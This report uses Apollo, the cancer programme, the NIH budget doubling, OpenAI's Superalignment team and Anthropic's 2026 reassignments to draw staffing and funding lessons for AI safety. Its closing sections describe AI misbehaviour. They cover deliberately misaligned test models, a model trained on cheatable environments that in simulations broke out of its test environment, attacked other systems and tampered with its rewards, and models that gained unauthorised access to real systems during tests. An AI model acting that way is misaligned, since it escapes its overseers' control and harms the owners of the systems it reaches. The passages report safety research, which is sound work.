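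### How NASA grew

NASA started with existing teams. *NASA Historical Data Book, 1958-1968* (Van Nimmen, Bruno and Rosholt, 1976) describes how NASA took over all of the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, an aviation research agency with about 8,000 employees. NASA later absorbed Wernher von Braun's Army rocket team, about 5,000 people, and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which Caltech ran.

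After Kennedy's speech, money and people arrived much faster. The table combines the Data Book's totals with government staff counts from Levine's *Managing NASA in the Apollo Era* (1982).

| Year | Budget ($m) | NASA's own staff | Contractor staff | Share working for contractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 524 | 10,200 | 36,500 | 78% |
| 1961 | 964 | 17,500 | 57,500 | 77% |
| 1962 | 1,825 | 23,500 | 115,700 | 83% |
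| 1963 | 3,674 | 29,500 | 218,800 | 88% |
| 1964 | 5,100 | 32,000 | 347,600 | 92% |
| 1965 | 5,250 | 34,300 | 376,700 | 92% |
| 1966 | 5,175 | 35,700 | 360,300 | 91% |
| 1967 | 4,968 | 35,900 | 273,200 | 88% |
| 1968 | 4,589 | 35,000 | 211,200 | 86% |

The budgets are for fiscal years, and some of the contractor figures are the total minus NASA's own staff. The figures cover everything NASA did, and Apollo never took more than 60% of the agency's effort. *Appendix H*, a table of NASA funding, lists $1m for Apollo studies in 1961 and $617m for the programme in 1963.

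The total workforce grew almost ninefold between 1960 and 1965, or about 54% a year. It grew fastest in 1961–62, by 86%, whereas the much smaller Radiation Laboratory had roughly tripled its staff each year.

NASA's own staff of scientists and engineers grew from 3,500 to 13,500 over the same five years, or 31% a year. That is not much faster than the growth in technical AI safety staff between 2022 and 2025. The rest of the programme's rapid expansion came from companies that already had factories, managers and engineers.

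Most of the people NASA hired directly were experienced. According to Levine, 40% of the scientists and engineers who joined in 1961–62 came from other parts of the federal government, 32% came from industry, and about 22% were new graduates. Pay was an obstacle. Between 1955 and early 1960, NASA and its predecessor lost more than 250 experienced people, 73 of them to three companies. Congress let NASA hire up to 260 people outside the usual civil-service pay rules and raised the limit to 425 in 1961, but the Bureau of the Budget later refused a request for 750. A government institute for AI safety would probably need a similar exemption to compete with the frontier companies.

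### How a small staff supervised a large one

In 1964 contractors had 68,800 scientists and engineers working on NASA projects, five to six for every one employed by NASA. The agency could oversee so many because it did not manage them individually. Its engineers planned the missions, wrote the specifications, helped choose the contractors and checked the results. The contractors did the detailed design, trained their own staff and hired subcontractors. *The Program Management Concept* counts more than 250 subcontractors for the Saturn rockets alone.

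For a large contract, one of NASA's centres wrote a plan that set out the work, the funding, the schedule and the likely bidders. A board then ranked the companies' proposals, and the head of NASA made the final choice on contracts of $5m or more. Judging the proposals took expertise, and Levine gives this as a main reason NASA kept its own laboratories. People who had never built a spacecraft or run an experiment could not tell whether a contractor was doing the work well. Von Braun also thought that good engineers would leave unless they could "keep in touch with the hardware and its problems".

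NASA awarded a separate contract for each large part of the rocket and spacecraft. Boeing, North American Aviation and Douglas each built one of the Saturn V rocket's three stages, and North American also built the main spacecraft. Grumman built a separate lander, which was needed because NASA's managers chose lunar orbit rendezvous in June 1962. In this method, one spacecraft stays in orbit around the Moon while a smaller one lands and then returns to it.

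These parts had to fit together, so the companies had to agree on the interfaces, meaning the fittings, electrical connections and signals where one part met the next. If the interfaces and the weight stayed the same, Grumman could change the inside of its lander without consulting Boeing. When a change to a critical system might affect other parts, NASA required that everyone responsible for them be told first.

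NASA did not have enough staff to fit the parts together and test the result. It asked the telephone company AT&T to set up a firm called Bellcomm, which worked out what the lunar missions required. NASA also hired General Electric to check the spacecraft before launch. It barred both companies from supplying major parts of the rocket or spacecraft, so that neither would judge its own products. An AI safety programme could apply the same rule to the companies it pays to test models.

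The arrangement was expensive and left NASA short of some skills. NASA often could not describe a new part precisely in advance, so most of its early research contracts covered a company's costs and added a fixed fee. A company that overspent therefore lost almost nothing. NASA gradually moved to contracts that rewarded good performance and penalised bad, increasing their number from one in 1961 to 34 in 1964. Robert Gilruth, who directed the Houston centre responsible for the spacecraft, wrote at the end of 1968 that his own staff should have been larger. He thought they were "very weak in systems engineering", the work of making sure the whole design would meet its purpose.

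NASA could divide the work in this way because everyone agreed on what would count as success. Van Nimmen and colleagues write that NASA differed from other agencies partly because there was little room for dispute about whether the mission had succeeded. Engineers could also work backwards from the landing, which determined what the spacecraft had to carry. The weight of the spacecraft then determined how powerful the rocket had to be. Each company therefore had a target, and tests could show whether it had been met.

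NASA's work on aircraft shows how much this depended on the problem. Levine writes that the main obstacles in spaceflight were technology and money. Aircraft noise and crowded airports also involved regulation, markets and public attitudes, so NASA could not treat them as purely technical problems.

An AI safety funder could buy tests and monitoring tools the way NASA bought rocket stages. It could not yet write a specification for a system with safe aims, because researchers do not agree on what would show that such a system worked. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, uses "Apollo" to name one level of difficulty that AI safety might have, though the problem could also be harder than that.

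### The fire of 1967

On 27 January 1967, fire swept through an Apollo spacecraft during a launch-pad test at Cape Kennedy, Florida, killing the three astronauts inside, Virgil Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee. Their mission is now usually called Apollo 1, though official reports call it Apollo 204.

Within a day of the Apollo 1 fire, NASA set up a review board chaired by Floyd Thompson, the director of its Langley Research Center. *Chariots for Apollo* names an astronaut and a spacecraft designer among the board's members. The Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences held a separate review.

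The board reported on 5 April. It thought a minor malfunction had most probably started the fire but could not identify which one, according to *Moonport*, a history of the launch site. BTW Media lists the six conditions the board held responsible for the disaster. The cabin was sealed and full of pressurised oxygen, and it contained a lot of material that could burn. The wiring was vulnerable, as were the pipes that carried a flammable coolant. The crew had no adequate means of escape, and preparations for rescue and medical help were also inadequate. NZPA-Reuter's *Apollo Disaster* quotes the board's verdict: "Adequate safety precautions were neither established nor observed."

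People often cite the fire as a case of schedule pressure overriding safety. This is an inference about why NASA and its contractors let the six conditions arise, since the schedule is not one of them. The inference is plausible because fixing any of them would have taken time and Kennedy's deadline was less than three years away. Levine reports that in August 1968 Gilruth said people had felt all along that someone should search the spacecraft for "sneak circuits", unintended paths for electricity, but nobody had been available to do it. The programme had left a known safety check undone despite having hundreds of thousands of workers, though a sneak circuit may have had nothing to do with the fire.

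Boeing eventually did these checks under a contract that NASA arranged after the fire. Its engineers examined whether the rocket and spacecraft would work together, and advised NASA before each launch. Boeing also made the rocket's first stage, so NASA separated testing from manufacture less than it had with Bellcomm.

The board called for changes to the spacecraft, and NZPA-Reuter reported fears that the redesign would make the United States lose the race to the Moon. By January 1968 NASA had made substantial progress on the board's recommendations. Choosing what the astronauts should breathe was difficult. According to NASA's account of the follow-up, a mixture of two gases would reduce the danger of fire but could give the crew the bends (bubbles of gas in the body) if the cabin suddenly lost pressure. NASA was prepared to use air on the ground if full-scale fire tests showed it was necessary.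 The first landing came two and a half years after the fire, within Kennedy's deadline.

The board's *Findings, Determinations And Recommendations* treated reliability as necessary for both safety and mission success. A spacecraft that killed its crew had also failed in its mission, so NASA had a strong reason to correct the faults once it understood them. A frontier AI company may lack that reason, because a model can do profitable work for its users while putting other people at risk.

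### The workforce after the goal was met

The workforce began to shrink in 1966, three years before the landing, as Apollo moved from development to flights. By 1971 NASA and its contractors had about 150,000 people, down from 411,000. Contractors had cut their numbers by two-thirds since 1965, while NASA's own staff had fallen by about a fifth from their peak. *Moonport* reports that the number of people working on Apollo launches at the Florida launch site halved between 1968 and mid-1970.

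The cuts did more damage than the totals show. The Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which had developed the Saturn rockets, had to cut 700 staff in 1968. Levine found that its research staff left at three times the rate of the year before, including many who were not on the list for dismissal. Young scientists and engineers left in especially large numbers. Von Braun, the centre's director, thought the worst effect was the break-up of teams that had taken years to form. NASA as a whole recruited 925 college students in 1966 but fewer than 200 in 1970.

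Webb, who led NASA from 1961 to 1968, had accepted that a programme with a definite goal would have to contract once it succeeded. He also avoided committing NASA to a large successor, because NASA's supporters in Congress and elsewhere warned him that any sign of one could lose Apollo the votes it needed. So when the cuts came, NASA had no agreed plan for using the people it had gathered.

Funding for AI safety research could fall sharply even though no event like the Moon landing would complete the field's work. For example, many of its donors depend on share prices, which could drop. NASA's experience suggests that the youngest researchers would be among the first to lose their jobs. In such a small field, losing them would also leave fewer people to supervise the next group of newcomers. A funder could reduce this risk by setting aside several years of salaries before it hires.

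### Apollo as a model for AI

In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) argue that Apollo is a better model for a national AI programme than the Manhattan Project. Matt Chessen is a former diplomat who works at the research organisation RAND, and Craig Martell was the Defense Department's first chief digital and AI officer. They were responding to the US-China commission's proposal for a race to artificial general intelligence. They also want the United States to build it, but they object to a secret, military programme with a single purpose.

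They argue that secrecy would put power over AI in a few hands and make the public suspicious of it, just as they think the link with nuclear weapons made people suspicious of nuclear power. They also argue that a race to build huge data centres and power stations would favour China, which expands its infrastructure faster. Finally, they expect advanced AI to be more like a general-purpose technology than a decisive weapon, so they think the country that applies it most widely will gain most.

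Their programme would have seven aims:

1. spread AI through the economy, partly by education;
2. develop practical uses in areas such as health care;
3. fund technical approaches that companies neglect;
4. invest heavily in research on safety and security;
5. build a national store of data;
6. expand the supply of energy;
7. use diplomacy to avoid a dangerous race with China.

By one estimate, Apollo and the Manhattan Project each cost about 0.4% of American output a year, which would now be $100bn. That is about 250 times Coefficient Giving's published grants for AI safety in 2025. Most of the seven aims would make AI more capable or more widely used, so the case for them does not support a programme limited to safety research.

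Their argument for openness applies best to AI safety. Outside scientists can find mistakes in a safety method only if they can see it, and public results may reassure other countries that the work is not a cover for building weapons. The law required NASA to work largely in the open, and Webb recalled telling reporters and scientists from the eighty countries that cooperated with the agency, "Come and bring your camera." But according to Levine, Webb refused in 1967 to release key documents about North American's spacecraft contract. An AI safety programme would also have reason to keep some work secret, since a detailed method for breaking a model's safeguards could help an attacker.

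Funding neglected approaches is also useful in AI safety, where nobody knows which approach will work. NASA did this to some extent alongside Apollo. One of its offices funded research that no planned mission needed, and Webb defended the policy to Congress by arguing that not every development should have to be used. NASA also gave the contract for one Saturn stage to North American instead of Douglas, partly so that a third company would learn to work with liquid hydrogen fuel.

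Apollo gives less support to their hope of avoiding a race. Congress created NASA in response to the first Soviet satellites, and Kennedy set the lunar goal in response to Gagarin's flight. Apollo was public and civilian, but the United States and the Soviet Union still raced. A programme that produced only safety research would give a rival less to fear, but mainly because of its output rather than the name the government gave it.

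Chessen and Martell also want to avoid a single goal, because they expect AI to matter in many fields. Apollo's single goal let NASA write specifications, divide the work among companies and know when it had finished. A safety programme without one could still adopt NASA's openness and use of contractors, but it would need another way to decide which work to buy and whether it had succeeded.

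## The war on cancer and the doubling of the US biomedical research budget

Apollo's success encouraged Americans to try a similar effort against disease. In January 1971 President Richard Nixon called for an effort to conquer cancer as concentrated as those that had split the atom and taken men to the Moon. Congress passed the National Cancer Act that December, and the budget of the National Cancer Institute (NCI) climbed steeply. Between 1998 and 2003 the government doubled the budget of NCI's parent agency, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of basic biological research. Funding for cancer research grew faster than understanding of the disease, and the later doubling drew in more scientists than NIH could support afterwards.

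### The campaign for the National Cancer Act

Mary Lasker, a wealthy New Yorker, had campaigned for medical research for decades. The National Library of Medicine's *Cancer Wars* describes how she and her husband took over a cancer charity that had 1,000 members and spent none of its $102,000 yearly budget on research. They introduced advertising methods, raised far more money and promoted the idea that research could produce a cure. Lasker also steered cancer research in new directions, at times over scientists' objections.

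By the late 1960s Lasker thought the government was still spending too little. On 9 December 1969 her Citizens Committee for the Conquest of Cancer ran a full-page advertisement in the Washington Post headlined "Mr. Nixon: You can cure cancer", according to KFF Health News' *The War on Cancer at 50*. She also placed newspaper advertisements to pressure Congress. *50 years ago this week President Nixon signed the National Cancer Act* (Emanuel, 2021) quotes a 1972 interview in which she recalled that House members had never faced such advertisements before, and that their constituents began telephoning and sending telegrams. Nixon signed the National Cancer Act on 23 December 1971.

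Many scientists doubted that cancer research was ready for a programme like Apollo. Craig Thompson, then president of the Memorial Sloan Kettering cancer centre in New York, explained the objection decades later in the centre's *Mission Possible*. He said that NASA had all the physics it needed when it planned the Moon landings, so the task was mainly engineering, whereas cancer researchers do not understand enough of the basic science to engineer a solution. He thought this applied both to 1971 and to the "Cancer Moonshot" that the government announced in 2016.

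### What the cancer money achieved

One of the Act's sponsors recalled in a statement published by The Cancer Letter (2025) that NCI's annual budget rose from under $200m to $1bn in the first decade, when it made up 30% of the NIH budget. That is growth of at least 17% a year, but consumer prices more than doubled over the same ten years, so the institute's real spending power a little more than doubled.

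Researchers did not find the cure that the advertisements had promised. The American death rate from cancer, adjusted for the ageing of the population, kept rising until about 1991, twenty years after the Act. It has since fallen by about a third, but research accounts for only part of the decline, because less smoking and earlier detection of some cancers also contributed.

The Act's defenders point to the basic research it paid for. Frank Rauscher, who directed NCI from 1972 to 1976, wrote in a statement collected by the Cancer History Project that the Act let the institute continue and expand its research on cancer-causing viruses. He thought identifying oncogenes, genes that can make a cell cancerous when they change or become overactive, might be among the programme's most important legacies. The sponsor quoted in The Cancer Letter also credits research under the Act with giving rise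 to the biotechnology industry. Treatments based on oncogene research took much longer to reach patients. Imatinib, which blocks the product of one oncogene and turned a deadly leukaemia into a manageable disease for most patients, reached the American market in 2001, thirty years after the Act.

These witnesses had run or created the programme, and the virus research had begun in the mid-1960s, so it is hard to tell how much the Act contributed to the later success. Broader evidence supports their claim that such research is slow to produce benefits. In *The Returns to Government R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) examined every significant change since the Second World War in the research budgets of five large federal agencies. They estimate that non-defence research returned 140 to 210%, counting its effect on the productivity of American business. Clancy, in *Government Funding for R&D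 and Productivity Growth*, summarises their finding that productivity tends to rise 8 to 15 years after the government adds to its stock of research.

Basic research on AI safety could well repay its cost in the same way. But a funder who expects dangerous systems within five years could not count on a result that takes ten or thirty. For that funder, the record of the Cancer Act favours spending first on methods that already work to some degree, such as tests and monitoring, while also funding basic research in case there is more time.

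### The doubling of the NIH budget

By 1998 biomedical research was a large and successful field, with universities, laboratories and a long-established system for judging proposals. A bipartisan coalition in Congress wanted to double NIH's budget over ten years. The Clinton administration chose to do it in five, and the Bush administration completed the increase in 2003. Freeman and Van Reenen (2009), in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, used the episode to study how a sudden rise in funding affects scientists' careers.

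NIH's yearly spending rose from about $14bn to $27bn, an increase of 76% after general inflation. Biomedical research costs were rising faster than other prices, and the increase was 66% after adjusting for them. Budget growth then slowed to 3% in 2004 and 2.2% in 2005, and the budget was flat in the next two years. By 2007 inflation in research costs had reduced its value by 10.9%.

Most academic biologists who want to run a laboratory need an R01, NIH's standard grant to an individual scientist and their team. The table adds together Freeman and Van Reenen's figures for first-time and previously funded applicants for R01s and equivalent grants. The 2006 budget figure is calculated from the growth rates above.

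| | 1998 | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH budget | $14bn | $27bn | about $28bn |
| Scientists applying | 17,139 | 20,027 | 22,946 |
| Applications | 20,483 | 24,702 | 29,221 |
| Grants awarded | 6,327 | 7,450 | 6,061 |
| Success rate, first-time applicants | 22.7% | 20.5% | 14.7% |
| Success rate, previously funded applicants | 35.0% | 35.1% | 23.6% |

NIH awarded fewer of these grants in 2006 than in 1998, despite having twice the money, partly because the grants had become larger. The average award for a new project rose from about $217,000 in 1997 to $360,000 in 2006. Success rates were also low because a third more scientists were applying, and each sent in slightly more applications.

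Scientists who feared losing their laboratories kept applying for grants. In 2003, 51% of those who won a grant for a new project succeeded with the first version of their proposal; by 2007, only 28% did. The others had to revise and resubmit, which could delay a project by perhaps a year. Freeman and Van Reenen point out that the scientists who write proposals also review them, so every extra application takes time from both research and reviewing.

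Young researchers were in the weakest position. During the doubling, the number of postdocs (researchers with a doctorate who work in a senior scientist's laboratory, usually on short contracts) grew by 18% in the biological sciences, while the number of senior faculty in the life sciences grew by 13%. Much of the increase in postdocs came from abroad, and about half of these foreign-born scientists had earned their doctorates outside the United States. In the 1970s, about three-quarters of postdocs went on to academic jobs. Freeman and Van Reenen expected no more than 20 to 30% of the larger group in the 2000s to find academic research positions.

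The average age at which scientists received their first R01 grant rose from 35.2 in 1970 to 42.9 in 2005. The rise began long before the doubling, and the ratio of postdocs to tenured faculty had already gone from 0.54 in 1987 to 0.77 in 1999, so the doubling did not cause it. But NIH did not use its large amount of new money to help younger scientists become independent. In 2005, only 3% of these grants went to people aged 35 or under, compared with 22% in 1980.

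The evidence that the doubling produced more science is weak for a programme that added $13bn a year, although most scientists believe that it did. The number of biomedical papers from American laboratories grew at a steady rate after 1999, with no visible jump, but nobody knows how many would have appeared without the doubling. Freeman and Van Reenen also cite a study by Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren, which compared scientists who had narrowly won an NIH grant with others who had narrowly missed one. Winning made only a small difference to how much they published, though the difference was larger for younger scientists. This comparison probably understates the value of the money, because some of those who missed a grant would have found other support, and counting papers ignores their quality.

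### Why a flat budget left more researchers than grants

Freeman and Van Reenen explain the shortage with a model that economists normally apply to investment in factories. The number of active researchers this year, *K*, equals the newcomers, *I*, plus those who remain from last year:

*K*(this year) = *I* + (1 − *δ*) × *K*(last year)

where *δ* is the share who leave each year. While the field grows, it needs newcomers both to replace leavers and to fill new posts. When growth stops, it needs only replacements, so demand for newcomers collapses even though the field is larger than ever.

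Suppose a field has 10,000 researchers and 5% leave each year. It needs 500 newcomers a year to stay the same size. To double in five years, growing by the same percentage each year, it has to take in about 2,000 newcomers in the first year and 3,500 in the fifth. Once it reaches 20,000 researchers and stops growing, it needs only 1,000 a year. Universities that have expanded to train 3,500 people a year are then supplying a field with room for fewer than a third of them. If the field doubles over ten years, as the coalition in Congress had proposed for NIH's budget, the yearly intake peaks at about 2,300, and the fall at the end is much smaller.

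Faster growth is also more disruptive. Opening a laboratory disrupts the people around it, and Freeman and Van Reenen assume that opening five at once causes more than five times as much disruption as opening one. If disruption rises with the square of the number opened in a year, opening five laboratories in one year causes 25 units of disruption, while opening one a year for five years causes five units in total.

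The way American biologists staff their laboratories makes the problem worse. Students and postdocs do most of the experiments, and many of them hope to run their own laboratories. A senior scientist who trains ten people over a career needs only one successor. Alberts, Kirschner and colleagues (2014), in *Rescuing US biomedical research from its systemic flaws*, therefore argue that the system would produce too many scientists even if its budget changed smoothly. They write that it has "no built-in regulator", because laboratories quickly absorb any budget increase and then need a larger one. Harold Varmus, who co-wrote the paper, was director of NIH when the doubling began.

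Universities had financial reasons to grow. When NIH grants covered salaries, universities could also recover part of their overheads, including interest on new research buildings. So they hired scientists whose pay depended on winning grants and constructed buildings for them. When the budget stopped growing, thousands of faculty members were competing for their own salaries as well as for research money.

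By 2014, according to Alberts and colleagues, the success rate for NIH applications had fallen from around 30% to the low teens, and NIH's budget was worth at least 25% less than in 2003. They thought competition for grants was leading applicants and reviewers to prefer projects that were sure to produce something, and young scientists to stay close to the subjects of their training. Such caution would be a serious problem in AI safety, where a funder needs people to try ideas that may fail.

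The model applies more strongly to AI safety because the proposed growth is faster. If the field grew from 600 technical researchers to 6,000 in two years, and 10% left each year, it would need about 4,300 recruits in the second year but only 600 in the third to stay at 6,000. If a training programme had expanded to supply the second year's recruits, the field would then have jobs for only one in seven of its graduates. Most of the others could probably find well-paid work elsewhere in AI, so they would suffer less than unemployed biologists. But some would use skills that safety donors had paid for to make AI systems more capable.

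Alberts and colleagues propose several remedies that a safety funder could adopt. They want laboratories to employ more staff scientists, who have finished their training, do research without expecting to lead a group, and can also train newcomers and run shared equipment. They also want higher pay for postdocs, which would make laboratory heads think harder before taking on another trainee, and a rolling five-year plan for the federal research budget. Freeman and Van Reenen suggest adding a small sum to each grant, which the university would keep in reserve to support its researchers when funding levels off.

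### When extra money becomes higher pay

NIH could expand its laboratories quickly partly because postdocs were available from around the world. Where the supply of suitable people is fixed, more money raises their pay. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, explains this with the equation *E* = *N* × *w*. Equipment aside, spending on research (*E*) equals the number of researchers (*N*) times their average pay (*w*), so if *N* cannot change, doubling *E* doubles *w*.

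The number of researchers, *N*, can usually change a little. Economists measure this with the elasticity of supply, *ε*, which is the percentage by which *N* rises when pay, *w*, rises by 1%. *N* grows in proportion to *w* to the power *ε*, and total spending to the power 1 + *ε*. Doubling the budget therefore raises both pay and staff by 41% if the elasticity is 1, but raises staff by 74% and pay by only 15% if it is 4.

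In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), the economist Austan Goolsbee compared US federal research spending with the wages of scientific staff in the Current Population Survey, a large government survey of households. He found that higher spending raised pay significantly. Between 1980 and 1984, for example, federal research spending rose by 11% relative to the size of the economy, mainly because of defence. According to Romer, Goolsbee's estimates imply that this increase raised physicists' pay by 6.2% and aeronautical engineers' pay by 5%.

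Some of the money that appeared to buy more research therefore went toward paying more for the same research. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of how well government research spending works may be 30 to 50% too high. Companies without government money also had to pay their scientists more, so they could afford less research.

Postrel (1999), in *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, reports a comparison that makes the result more convincing. In Goolsbee's data, which ran from 1968 to 1994, the gains went to aeronautical, mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers, whose skills defence projects needed, while mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defence work, saw no such rise. Postrel says that most of the extra money went into pay, but Goolsbee, in his own summary, claims only "a significant fraction".

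Other economists have found that government money can increase private research. In *The Intellectual Spoils of War*, Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019) studied 26 industries in the richer countries over 23 years, and French firms from 1980 to 2015. They used changes in defence spending, which mostly follow wars and politics, to isolate the effect of government money. When government-funded research in an industry rose by 10%, companies' own research spending rose by 5 to 6%. David, Hall and Toole (1999) had earlier reviewed about thirty studies and tended towards the same conclusion, though they warned against drawing a general rule from such different cases. Moretti and colleagues say that Goolsbee's effect could still dominate where an industry needs specialists who cannot quickly arrive from other industries or countries.

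Experienced AI safety researchers are already in short supply. If several new funders try to hire them at once, much of the money is likely to go into higher pay, and small non-profits will lose staff to richer ones. The supply of newcomers from neighbouring fields is much larger, provided they are willing to put up with the difficulty of changing subject. Immigration rules also affect the supply. Between 1986 and 1995, according to Romer, the number of science and engineering doctorates that American universities awarded to foreigners doubled, while the number awarded to citizens rose by only about a fifth.

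Safety research also needs computing power, which the equation leaves out. A safety group is a small customer in a very large market, so its purchases hardly affect the price. Grant money spent on computing should therefore buy more research even when the supply of researchers is fixed.

Higher pay can also help AI safety without increasing the total number of AI researchers. In Goolsbee's view, a scientist who moved from a private company to a government project added nothing to the total amount of research. But a safety funder achieves its aim if it persuades a researcher to switch from making models more capable to testing their safeguards. Paying more to hire someone from another safety group, however, adds no one to the field.

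## OpenAI's Superalignment team and emergency reassignments inside AI companies

A frontier AI company can expand its safety work without competing for scarce researchers by reassigning people and computers it already has. OpenAI promised to do this in July 2023, when it founded its Superalignment team, but closed the team ten months later. In 2026 Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 engineers to security and related work.

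### The plan of July 2023

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team led by Ilya Sutskever, the company's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team aimed to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence, AI much smarter than people, within four years. OpenAI thought such systems could arrive before the end of the decade. At the time, AI companies relied on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and training steers the model towards the ones they prefer. The method stops working when people cannot tell good answers from bad ones.

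OpenAI's solution was automated alignment research, in which AI systems do a large share of the work. The team would build a system about as good at alignment research as a person, then run it on a huge scale to work out how to align something smarter. First it had to make sure that this automated researcher was trustworthy, in three steps:

1. Train it on work that people find hard to judge, using other AI systems to help them. The team would also study whether good behaviour on tasks people can check carries over to tasks they cannot.
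2. Search automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the model.
3. Train some models to be misaligned on purpose, and see whether these methods catch them.

Leike expected AI systems to provide nearly all of the team's growth. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), a podcast interview, he said the team had about 20 people, might have 30 by the end of the year and would probably not exceed 100. He wanted to automate 99% or 99.9% of its tasks. If people still do a share *h* of the work, including checking what the AI does, and the rest takes none of their time, each person's output rises by a factor of 1/*h*. Automating 99% therefore gives a hundredfold gain, but automating 80% gives only a fivefold one.

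The plan would have avoided the shortage of mentors, but it needed better models than OpenAI had. Leike said the team had tried GPT-4 for alignment research and found it "just not very useful". He hoped to know by mid-2025 how to align the automated researcher, and to have mostly built it by mid-2026.

OpenAI asked machine learning researchers with no experience of alignment to apply, much as the Radiation Laboratory had taken in nuclear physicists. In December 2023 it also set aside $10m for outsiders through its *Superalignment Fast Grants*, in partnership with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Universities, non-profits and individuals could apply for $100,000 to $2m, and graduate students for $150,000 for a year. OpenAI said it would answer applicants within four weeks of the deadline. University of Oxford's *Oxford Engineers Secure Prestigious OpenAI Grant for AI research*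 (2024) puts the acceptance rate below 2%, so even 20 awards would imply more than 1,000 applications. Many people were evidently willing to work on the subject if paid, though nobody knows how many would have done it well.

### The promised computing power

OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Leike said this included machines on order as well as those in use. He thought a smaller share might not have looked serious, while a much larger one would have raised doubts about whether OpenAI could still train new models.

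*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the Superalignment team who said it never received anything close to the promised 20%. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and executives routinely turned down the team's requests for extra capacity in between. One source said nobody had explained how to measure the promise, which could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the fourth. The shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

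Five of Kahn's sources said the compute shortage grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the shortage had existed from the beginning. The sources were all anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn, but Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

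In the summer of 2024, Senator Schatz's office published a letter in which senators asked OpenAI what it was doing to keep the promise. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported OpenAI's answer that it would continue to uphold the promise. OpenAI added that the promise had always covered safety work across the company, but gave no figure for what it had provided so far.

OpenAI said in the original announcement that many teams would contribute, which partly supports its position. But it pledged the computing power to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", which is much narrower than safety work in general and would not obviously include making the current version of ChatGPT safer.

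The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could still keep the literal promise. Growth makes that easier, because if a company's computing power increases tenfold, 20% of the old total is only 2% of the new one. But the team planned to use the computing power for research, and capacity that arrived in the fourth year could not support research in the first. A pledge that set an amount for each quarter and let an outsider check it would have protected the team better.

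### The end of the team

In April 2024 OpenAI fired two researchers who had worked on the project, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, according to Engadget (2024). Sutskever and Leike left in May. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

OpenAI closed the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other work. Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reports that the company described this as integrating the work more deeply with its research teams and said the change had begun weeks earlier. John Schulman, another co-founder, took over safety research but left within three months.

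In December 2023 the team published a paper describing experiments in which a weaker AI model successfully supervised a stronger one. The weaker model stood in for people supervising a superintelligence, so researchers could study the problem with existing models. The work addressed only part of the first step in the plan, and the team closed long before it could build an automated researcher.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, said that the company once had about 30 people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence and that about 16 remained by August (*Exodus at OpenAI*, Goldman, 2024). Those who left included Collin Burns, who led the research on how supervision carries over to harder tasks. Some of those who stayed continued similar projects on other teams, and Leike moved to Anthropic. The field therefore kept many of the people, but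 OpenAI no longer had a team with its own leaders and a four-year goal.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave a different explanation, writing that people who expect "an impending Great Evil" often become more extreme until their organisation sidelines them. The Decoder considered a related theory, that OpenAI's managers had cut the team's resources because they no longer thought such powerful AI was close, but noted that Schulman's statements contradicted it. In each explanation, the team's resources depended on what OpenAI's managers thought of the danger and of the people warning about it.

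### Staff moves in 2026

In early April 2026, Anthropic's security team began directing a company-wide security effort that, where necessary, took priority over other work, including research. Anthropic had decided that its defences were falling behind. Its Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and its staff were using AI agents on a scale that older security methods could not handle.

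Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, while product teams stopped developing most new features. Some researchers also moved from model training to safeguards and security. Each team had to meet strict conditions before returning to its previous work, and most had returned by early summer.

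The 150 engineers outnumbered the 40 safety researchers listed at Anthropic in the 2025 headcount by nearly four to one, and the company did not have to recruit them. But they did engineering work, such as reducing the number of accounts with access to the company's models, blocking outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default and retiring old systems. Experienced engineers can do this without research taste, the ability to judge which questions and methods are worth pursuing. Managers could also define when the work was finished, because they could check, for example, whether a cluster still let traffic out.

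Anthropic's work on training environments that spring included more research. These environments are sets of tasks on which a model practises and earns rewards. Some rewarded cheating, and Anthropic was producing new ones faster than it could check them. Its response in April was mostly quality control. It stopped all changes for about a month, rebuilt the system and flagged problems in more than 10% of the environments.

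Researchers then tested the faults' possible effects by deliberately training a model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, this model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, and it would tamper with its own rewards. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved as much. Few outsiders could have run the experiment, because it needed a large model and the company's own training environments.

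The April effort missed an important weakness. In July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. An outside tester's environment had been mistakenly connected to the internet. The engineers had strengthened Anthropic's own systems, but the company usually checked evaluations only afterwards, by reviewing a sample of the records.

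The moves at OpenAI that journalists reported in 2026 mainly changed who managed safety staff. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that OpenAI transferred seven people whose team had promoted the company's mission of benefiting humanity. In July, OpenAI put safety and research under one vice-president (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*).

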